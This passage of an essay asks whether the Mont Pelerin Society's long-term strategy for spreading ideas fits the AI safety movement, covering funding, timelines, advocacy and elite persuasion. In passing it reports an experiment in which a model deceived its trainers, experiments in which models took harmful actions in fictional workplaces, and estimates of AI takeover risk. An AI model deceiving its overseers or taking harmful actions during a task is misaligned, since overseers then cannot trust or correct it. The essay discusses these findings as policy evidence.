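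Vaughan does not mention some of Alkire and Ritchie's other reservations. He writes that Hayek worked to establish the Chicago school of economics, but they report that Chicago's economics department refused to take Hayek, who became a professor of social and moral sciences instead. On Chile, Vaughan describes Chicago-trained economists who seized an opportunity and reduced inflation and poverty. Alkire and Ritchie add that the generals had not at first intended free-market reforms. They also report a suggestion that the economists' loyalty to their doctrine left them less able to respond to the shocks that led to the crisis of 1982. Their paper ends with the unsolved problem of how a movement can promote its ideas strategically and also keep criticising them, for which they knew of no clear precedent.

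### Muehlhauser's eight fields

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) learned of the case through early discussions of Vaughan's article, while he was studying how philanthropists had helped young fields grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) explains that he chose cases mostly because they resembled the field of AI-risk research, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and because they had left helpful sources. He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other seven fields more quickly, and he warns that his impressions of those seven are "even more likely to be mistaken".

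He found that funders of young fields usually try the obvious things, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. His typical example is American geriatrics, on which the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million by 2012, with some disappointments but a good overall result.

Bioethics cost far less. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. Foundations helped fund two institutes, whose scholars were ready when courts and government commissions began seeking experts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a medical ethics course. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did.

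The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks this happened because American doctors had stopped making authoritative statements about ethics. In Britain and the Netherlands, where medical societies kept their authority, bioethicists remained second-tier. The money had a large effect in America because hardly anybody else was claiming authority over medical ethics. Hayek faced stronger opposition in 1947, when economists who favoured a managed economy were confident and well established.

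Muehlhauser concludes that the rise of neoliberalism was "a victory for an explicit strategy of decades-long investment" in developing and spreading a set of ideas. He had skimmed histories by both supporters and critics and found the usual story roughly accurate, though he thought it played down luck and, above all, big business. Neoliberal policies were likely to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who were unusually able to promote them. He writes that this may be the biggest reason for the movement's success. If so, the same approach might work less well for a movement whose ideas do not favour anyone so rich and powerful.

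These judgements do not fit together very well, because if business interests were the biggest reason, the strategy explains less than the word "victory" suggests. *New Report on Early Field Growth*, the short post that announced the study, kept the verdict and the warning about other movements but left out the stronger statement about causes, so anyone who read only the post would have come away more optimistic. The two judgements can be partly reconciled, since Muehlhauser says that business promoted the ideas most aggressively from the 1970s onwards, after scholars had spent decades developing them. Strategy might then explain why the ideas were ready, and business why they spread, though his quick reading of the histories was not meant to separate the two.

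### Movements without rich beneficiaries

American environmentalism grew without help of this kind, and often hindered big business. The share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17 to 53 percent between 1965 and 1970. Foundations gave early money to almost all the new environmental organisations, but most of the movement's support came from ordinary members and small donors. Muehlhauser thinks major philanthropists assisted very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970.

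Some of the environmental movement's success was close to accidental. Senator Henry Jackson's 1969 law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. Environmental groups had almost no part in passing it and at first did not think it very important. Later they noticed that it let them sue, and the courts read its vague wording broadly.

Environmentalists won without rich beneficiaries, but they did not use Hayek's method, so their success does not show that his method can work without them. Bioethics is a closer comparison. A few foundations paid for it, no industry stood to gain much, and it annoyed many doctors. This suggests that disinterested donors can be enough for a small field that nobody else has claimed.

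### Teles on learning without copying

To study the conservative legal movement, Muehlhauser relied on a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he thought might be the most impressive book he consulted. Conservatives had set up regional public-interest law firms with money from local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies.

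In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly the whole effort. He advised conservatives to organise by issue, depend less on business and compete in the universities. Several foundations moved their money accordingly, and a second generation of law firms won important Supreme Court cases, which the first had rarely done. This is some of the best evidence in Muehlhauser's study, because it compares one movement before and after a change of strategy. It isn't conclusive, because the Supreme Court had also become more conservative by then.

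Teles warns that the worst mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and law students, worked because it met a particular need among students who felt alienated at mostly liberal law schools. Teles recommends spread betting, or backing many different people and projects and learning from the results. He thinks patrons who knew their grantees well often judged them better than numerical measures would have.

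He also observes that some of the movement's most valuable results were by-products. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended the economics seminars that the law professor Henry Manne organised. They went because the seminars were interesting, and useful connections followed. A funder who had set out to buy a network of judges would probably have attracted fewer.

### The trouble with studying winners

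Most of these lessons come from movements that people chose to study because they had succeeded. Suppose fifty groups of scholars had each followed a patient plan to change opinion after the war, and only two had succeeded. Anyone who studied only those two would find patience in both and might recommend it, although 48 patient groups had failed. Muehlhauser's preference for cases with good sources probably makes this bias worse, since historians write more books about movements that won.

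He did include two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the nearest established fields.

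Those scientists resented the attention and tried to keep the newcomers out. By one cryonicist's account, researchers in low-temperature biology changed their societies' bylaws to block new members who practised cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Similarly, when the American government created its national nanotechnology programme, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field of molecular nanotechnology.

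These failures are a useful warning about publicity, but they only slightly correct the bias towards winners. Muehlhauser says that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims are doubtful, and neither field tried Hayek's strategy. To learn how often that strategy fails, we would need examples of groups that spent decades on scholarship, stayed out of politics and still failed, and Muehlhauser describes none. The first conservative law firms failed, but they belonged to a movement that later won.

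### The Hewlett Foundation tries it from the left

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California is a more informative example because it tried the strategy before anyone knew the result. In *Beyond Neoliberalism*, a 2018 memo to his board, Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, wrote that the funding of free-market ideas from the 1950s to the 1970s "may constitute the single most successful example of effective philanthropy in history". He argued that free-market thinking could no longer solve society's problems and that philanthropy could help to replace it, and he asked the board for $10 million over two years to explore the possibility.

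Kramer admired the earlier funders for supporting people rather than projects, and for being patient. He thought the critics of neoliberalism had many objections but no programme, and nothing like the sense of shared mission at Mont Pelerin. He also repeated Teles's warning against copying the earlier effort exactly, and said the history was not a blueprint, partly because universities are now much larger and the media more fragmented.

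All five of the histories that Kramer recommends also appear in Muehlhauser's bibliography, but the two men weighed them differently. Kramer, like Vaughan and like Alkire and Ritchie, quotes Keynes's claim that people vastly exaggerate the power of vested interests compared with that of ideas. Muehlhauser came close to the opposite view, so the histories evidently do not settle whether interests or ideas have more power.

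In December 2020 the Hewlett Foundation committed another $50 million over five years. Jennifer Harris, who ran the programme, told Inside Philanthropy that she had learned from the earlier funders to back individuals with ideas (*For Decades, Philanthropy Pushed Neoliberalism. Can It Help Society Move Past It?*). She funded both conservatives and progressives, though more of the money went to the left.

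About four years after Kramer's memo, the historian Quinn Slobodian reviewed the results in *The New Paradigm*, published in the journal *Democracy*. The journal had run a Hewlett-supported special issue on the subject in 2019, and Slobodian disclosed that Hewlett had also supported the new symposium and a project of his own. Within two years of the 2019 issue, Harris and several other contributors had taken roles under President Biden, which Slobodian called "an astonishing success". Their record in office was more mixed. The administration toughened antitrust enforcement and kept using tariffs, but its main spending bill had stalled by the end of 2021. Slobodian wrote that Kramer was borrowing a strategy from Hayek, and that Hayek had taken it from the socialists.

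A member of the Society replied on Econlib, an economics website, that this was not what Hayek had done. The Society had waited more than thirty years for friendly politicians, and its leading theorists had not gone into government. Its founders wanted to improve their arguments and, to some extent, just to talk to people who would not be outraged by them. The writer thought the left was really following Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who inspired attempts to change politics by first winning over cultural institutions.

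The reply is right about the theorists but too hasty about the other members, since Arthur Burns and Keith Joseph held high office. Its most interesting claim, for which the Econlib writer gives no figures, is that most journalists and teachers were still socialists at the height of Reagan's and Thatcher's success. If that is true, politics changed without the intellectuals, which counts against Hayek's theory more than against Slobodian's article.

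Hewlett's supporters have disagreed about how the effort is going. Drezner reports in *Regarding the Viability of Post-Neoliberalism* that the journalist Robert Kuttner left one of its conferences convinced that his side had "just about won the battle of ideas". Kramer was more careful, telling Inside Philanthropy in *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) that the neoliberal era was ending but that something worse might replace it. "We could fail, there's no question about it," he said. Hewlett has now committed more than $100 million to the effort, with a grant budget of $20 million for 2026.

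In December 2025 more than 300 people attended a conference at Harvard on what should follow neoliberalism, which Harris helped to open. The organisers' account, the Ash Center's *After Neoliberalism Conference Demonstrates Promise of Pluralism*, welcomed the common ground between left and right. Slobodian's *Post-Neoliberalism is the New Centrism* described that common ground as mostly vague talk about community and the dignity of work. It argued that the original neoliberals had shared a hatred of socialism, while the people at Harvard had no comparable enemy. *Inderjeet Parmar on the Hewlett Foundation* (Parmar 2026) is harsher, arguing that the foundation's programme renovates the existing system for competition with China and leaves corporate power in place.

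The economist Dani Rodrik, by contrast, believes a new consensus has already arrived, according to Mainly Macro's *A Post Neoliberal Consensus* (2026). This consensus holds that economic power is too concentrated, that neglected regions need good jobs and that governments should intervene actively in markets. Even if he is right, it's hard to say how much credit Hewlett deserves. Slobodian dates the break in trade policy to 2017, under President Trump, a year before Kramer wrote his memo. Hewlett's grantees may have influenced what Biden did with the new policy, but they did not start it. They have had only eight years, a quarter of the time between the first meeting at Mont Pelerin and Thatcher's election.

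## Whether the model fits AI safety

Muehlhauser's 2017 study appears to be the last prominent work on AI safety to treat the Society as a model. The closest later use came from outside the field, in the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's 2025 Reith Lectures for the BBC. In the third lecture, he compared the Fabian Society, a British socialist group founded in 1884, with the movement of Hayek and Friedman. In the last, on the dangers of AI, he said that "small groups of committed citizens have bent the arc of history towards justice" (quoted in the Ideas podcast episode *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish*, 2026).

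In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, the historian Lawrence Goldman objected that Bregman had credited the Fabians with ideas that predated the group. For example, members of Parliament had tried to give women the vote in 1867. The same objection applies to anyone who credits the Society with floating exchange rates.

Some people in AI safety have made arguments like Hayek's or Friedman's without mentioning the Society. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates should shift the range of policies people take seriously until a pause in AI development becomes politically plausible. Hayek had given liberals similar advice. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* is closer to Friedman, arguing that gradual coalition-building probably won't be enough and that plans should be ready for a sudden change in opinion, most likely after an AI disaster.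 Campaigners of all kinds think this way, so neither argument necessarily came from the Society.

### Thirty years or three

Thatcher took office 32 years after the first meeting at Mont Pelerin, and many people in AI expect to have far less time. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent or more. He uses the term to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can.

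METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The tasks are mostly in software, so the trend does not show when governments or companies will lose the chance to change course.

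To illustrate why the date matters so much, suppose the chance that the key decisions about AI are still open falls by a fixed percentage each year.

| Years until the work pays off | Chance still open, falling 10% a year | Chance still open, falling 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 40% |

If a decision has a 10 percent chance each year of being settled for good, a project that takes thirty years to influence it has to do about seventeen times as much good as one that takes three to be equally worthwhile. At 3 percent, it has to do a little more than twice as much, and a patient funder might reasonably choose the slower project. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is unlikely to be constant, since a treaty could keep decisions open for decades and fast progress could close several in a single year.

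Some decisions may also stay open longer than others. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a 2025 memo, proposes that the movement work on what happens after AGI arrives, including how to prevent a few people from gaining too much power and how to treat AI systems themselves. Societies could still be arguing about these questions long after engineers have settled how to train the models. Slow scholarship is more likely to influence those arguments than to influence the design of next year's safety tests. But on the near-term fight over regulation, a veteran campaigner on inequality and emissions seems right to say in *The current AI strategic landscape* that "We likely do not have time for slow going."

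Defenders of field-building can reply that much of it is quick. ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety, has had about 400 students in four years. Its founder, who now heads the French think tank CeSIA, counts about 150 of them working in the field, some at the European Union's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. He admits that he has a stake in the figure. It also doesn't separate out those who would have found such jobs anyway, and people who apply for a course in AI safety are already inclined towards the field. But if the course made the difference for only a third of the 150, those fifty extra people would still be a lot for a field this small. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted only about 500 people in its non-technical organisations.

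Bringing capable people together and giving them something to do is the part of the Society's example that transfers best, though it is also the least distinctive. A training course can prepare someone for a job within a year or two, but it cannot change a climate of opinion that fast. More training may not help much either unless there are jobs for the graduates. The head of CeSIA reports that applications to such programmes have grown much faster than the organisations that could employ the people they train.

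### Who pays

Muehlhauser thought that support from big business might have been the main reason free-market ideas won. AI safety has no comparable supporter. Nearly everybody would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, but hardly anybody would gain so much more than others that they would fund the work themselves. AI companies benefit from some safety work, because customers want models that behave as intended, but they benefit much less from rules that would slow them down. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

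The field has relied instead on a few rich people who believe in it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023. That is about $34 million a year. The Volker Fund's $1 million a year in the late 1940s would be worth perhaps $13 million now, so AI safety was already better funded than Hayek's cause had been at the same stage.

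The field has since gained other funders. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group critical of the focus on superintelligence, notes that governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists jointly back Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on how to keep AI systems pursuing their intended goals. OpenAI has given grants for similar work since 2023.

Wealth from the AI companies could soon far exceed all of this. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Under that pledge, a 1 percent stake would provide $800 million in donations for every $100 billion the company is worth, about three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in those eight years. How much of the pledged money will go to AI safety is unknown.

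Donations on this scale would relieve the shortage of funds but create a worse form of the dependence Hayek worried about. His donors ran chemical and oil companies, and a free-market scholar who offended them over tariffs could still suit them on most other questions. A donor with shares in an AI company has a fortune that depends on what the field studies, including whether that company should be allowed to release its next model. The donor may be sincere, as Shearmur said of Hayek's backers. Selling the shares before giving the money to an independent foundation would remove much of the conflict, though not the ties of friendship and gratitude.

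The AI safety field and the AI companies have been close from the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy later gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The Society's history has no real parallel, since Hayek's allies did not help to finance the ministries whose economic planning they opposed.

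Relying on a few donors also creates political problems. Anton Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior American officials watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main funders. Relying on a few donors can also narrow what the field will support. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how safety advocates helped to defeat the Trahan-Obernolte bill, a proposed American law on AI. He thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway, but he worries about the effect on politicians who care about safety, disagree with the field's usual views on regulation or the economy, and have now seen what happens to such proposals. Donors with different opinions might have saved the bill. Hayek likewise warned against judging people by their "soundness", and a field with one dominant funder is more exposed to that danger than his was.

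### Waiting for a crisis

The head of CeSIA argued in mid-2026 that a lack of political will had become the main obstacle to AI safety, ahead of gaps in research. His main evidence was that companies and governments were not taking cheap precautions they already knew about. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. The American government's AI plan had mentioned screening synthetic DNA orders, which could help stop someone from building a pathogen, but screening was still not compulsory.

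He also cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies carry on roughly as they are, and at about 19 percent under a strong international agreement that slows development. These are his personal judgements, and he earlier put the risk under such an agreement at 7 percent.

Friedman wanted ideas kept ready for a crisis. According to the CeSIA argument, an event becomes a crisis only if enough people already understand what it means and have a plan to promote. Many in the field had expected that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to shut it down. When Anthropic published an experiment in which a model did something like this, experts spent the following days arguing about whether it counted.

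In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. The officials the head of CeSIA met afterwards took cyberattacks more seriously, but few went on to worry about losing control of AI, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype.

He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He also concedes that Mythos may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risk than all the campaigning groups together. This weakens his case, because it suggests that the event mattered more than the advocacy. But officials responded much more on cybersecurity, where governments already had agencies and procedures, than on loss of control, where they had almost none. That is consistent with Friedman's view that the response to a crisis depends on the ideas already available.

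There is a good counterargument in favor of research. Nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, as the head of CeSIA accepts. Greenblatt's 19 percent is what remains even if politics goes about as well as anyone could hope. Research also gives advocates evidence. In all his presentations to policymakers, the head of CeSIA uses an experiment on "agentic misalignment" in which models took harmful actions in fictional workplaces.

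AI proposals go out of date, which is the more serious difficulty for anyone following Friedman. His proposal for floating exchange rates was as usable in 1973 as when he first made it. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Rules that applied only above a fixed amount of training compute had also become unworkable by then, because developers had found other ways to improve their models. An AI proposal left unchanged for twenty years would be useless, so researchers have to keep revising it.

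The dispute is therefore about proportions. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The head of CeSIA would like equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. Equal numbers seem easier to defend than three to one, given how quickly advocates' demands go out of date.

### Elites or a mass movement

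AI safety has mostly played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", with sympathisers taking jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. This resembles Hayek's approach but leaves out the journalists and teachers who were central to it. The inside game tries to influence officials directly, and the head of CeSIA wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most.

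The results have been uneven. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the G7 governments' statement on AI in summer 2025 did not contain the word "safety". By 2026 their ministers mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but still not loss of control.

Advocates may hardly have tried to persuade elites, so it may be too early to conclude that persuasion has failed. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction, while think tanks guard their respectability as if policymakers had heard it and needed careful persuading. His group, ControlAI, asks policymakers directly for meetings. One employee working alone in Canada got members of several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, 39 members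 of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That change took only about three years, though discussing a risk is still far from legislating.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) is the fullest argument against appealing to the public. He expects that a mass movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and that those worries would come to dominate it. Its members would also be unable to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Campaigners for safer roads, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits.

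Leicht also fears that funders could undermine the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed public opposition to the ban was genuine. If funders were known to be manufacturing such opposition, politicians could ignore it. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

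Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has tried to build one. According to *Strange bedfellows* (2026), the signatories of its "pro-human" declaration include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Broad wording helps such a coalition form, but it also makes it harder to tell which law the signatories would support.

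The AI industry and supporters of safety rules both set up campaign groups for the American midterm elections of November 2026. The head of CeSIA welcomes such groups but says they rarely reach the officials who decide. Election results are also hard to interpret as a sign of concern about extinction, because voters who want AI regulated may be thinking of jobs or children instead. Earlier polls found that many people were concerned about AI but few considered it a top priority. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, yet only about 1 percent named AI when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem.

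Public concern can evidently help safety advocates, and Leicht does not deny this. But he predicts that other issues will crowd out theirs. The test will be whether the new Congress passes any law on catastrophic risk, or only laws about jobs and chatbots.

### A technical field and a few companies

Hayek was explaining how political ideals spread among people who cannot judge them in detail. Some AI safety work does not need to spread that way. If a researcher finds a better way to detect deception in a model, an engineer can test it and use it the same month, even if no journalist or teacher hears of it. The climate of opinion matters more for questions such as how much risk is acceptable and who should decide.

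His theory describes the field's early years fairly well. Campos and Schiff credit two small institutes, Yudkowsky's in California and Nick Bostrom's in Oxford, with concepts such as "alignment" that researchers and governments now use routinely. Most of the institutes' members had no technical background in AI. They were a small group with a general picture of the future that other people took up.

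In a critical account based on dozens of interviews, Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists set out to remake academic fields from within. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky at first declined to recommend Yudkowsky's institute, partly because so few experts endorsed it. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, which left the funder free to decide who counted as an expert. One graduate student told the researchers that his knowledge of machine learning had not convinced him to enter the field, but arguments about the moral value of future people had. Campos and Schiff report the related complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

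The criticism is reasonable, because a funder that creates a field also shapes the people who will later judge its grants. But Karnofsky was largely right in 2015 that few academics were studying the problem, and somebody had to start. Another common criticism is less convincing now than when it was made. Crooked Timber (2023) accused Britain's AI summit of ignoring people whom faulty systems had already denied benefits or asylum, while focusing on dangers "hundreds of years from now". The complaint about present harms still stands, but few people now think the dangers are that distant.

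The Society's members argued their case inside universities, where opponents had to answer them. People in AI safety built their own blogs and institutes instead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this spared the field academia's drawbacks but perhaps deprived it of some of academia's strengths. The academic route would also have been slow. The political scientist Andy Hall told a Hoover Institution gathering that AI was changing faster than universities or policymakers could respond.

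AI differs most from Hayek's picture in who makes the decisions. He assumed that power lay with governments that answered to voters, who eventually followed the intellectuals. A handful of companies now decide what to train and when to release it, and Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes American policy in 2026 as a product of "executive power and corporate blueprints". Opinion still matters, but the opinions of a few thousand employees may matter more than those of the reading public. Many of those employees already know the safety arguments, and some joined because of them. Their companies are still racing, so agreement on the ideas has not been enough to change what the companies do.

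The companies have also begun to produce political philosophy. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a blog for a new team set up to ask how to restructure a free society for the age of AI. Dean Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) opens with a line from James Madison on the "encroaching spirit of power" and states that the views are Ball's own. The team's question is close to the one Hayek put to his guests in 1947, although Hayek took care that business did not appear to be behind the meeting.
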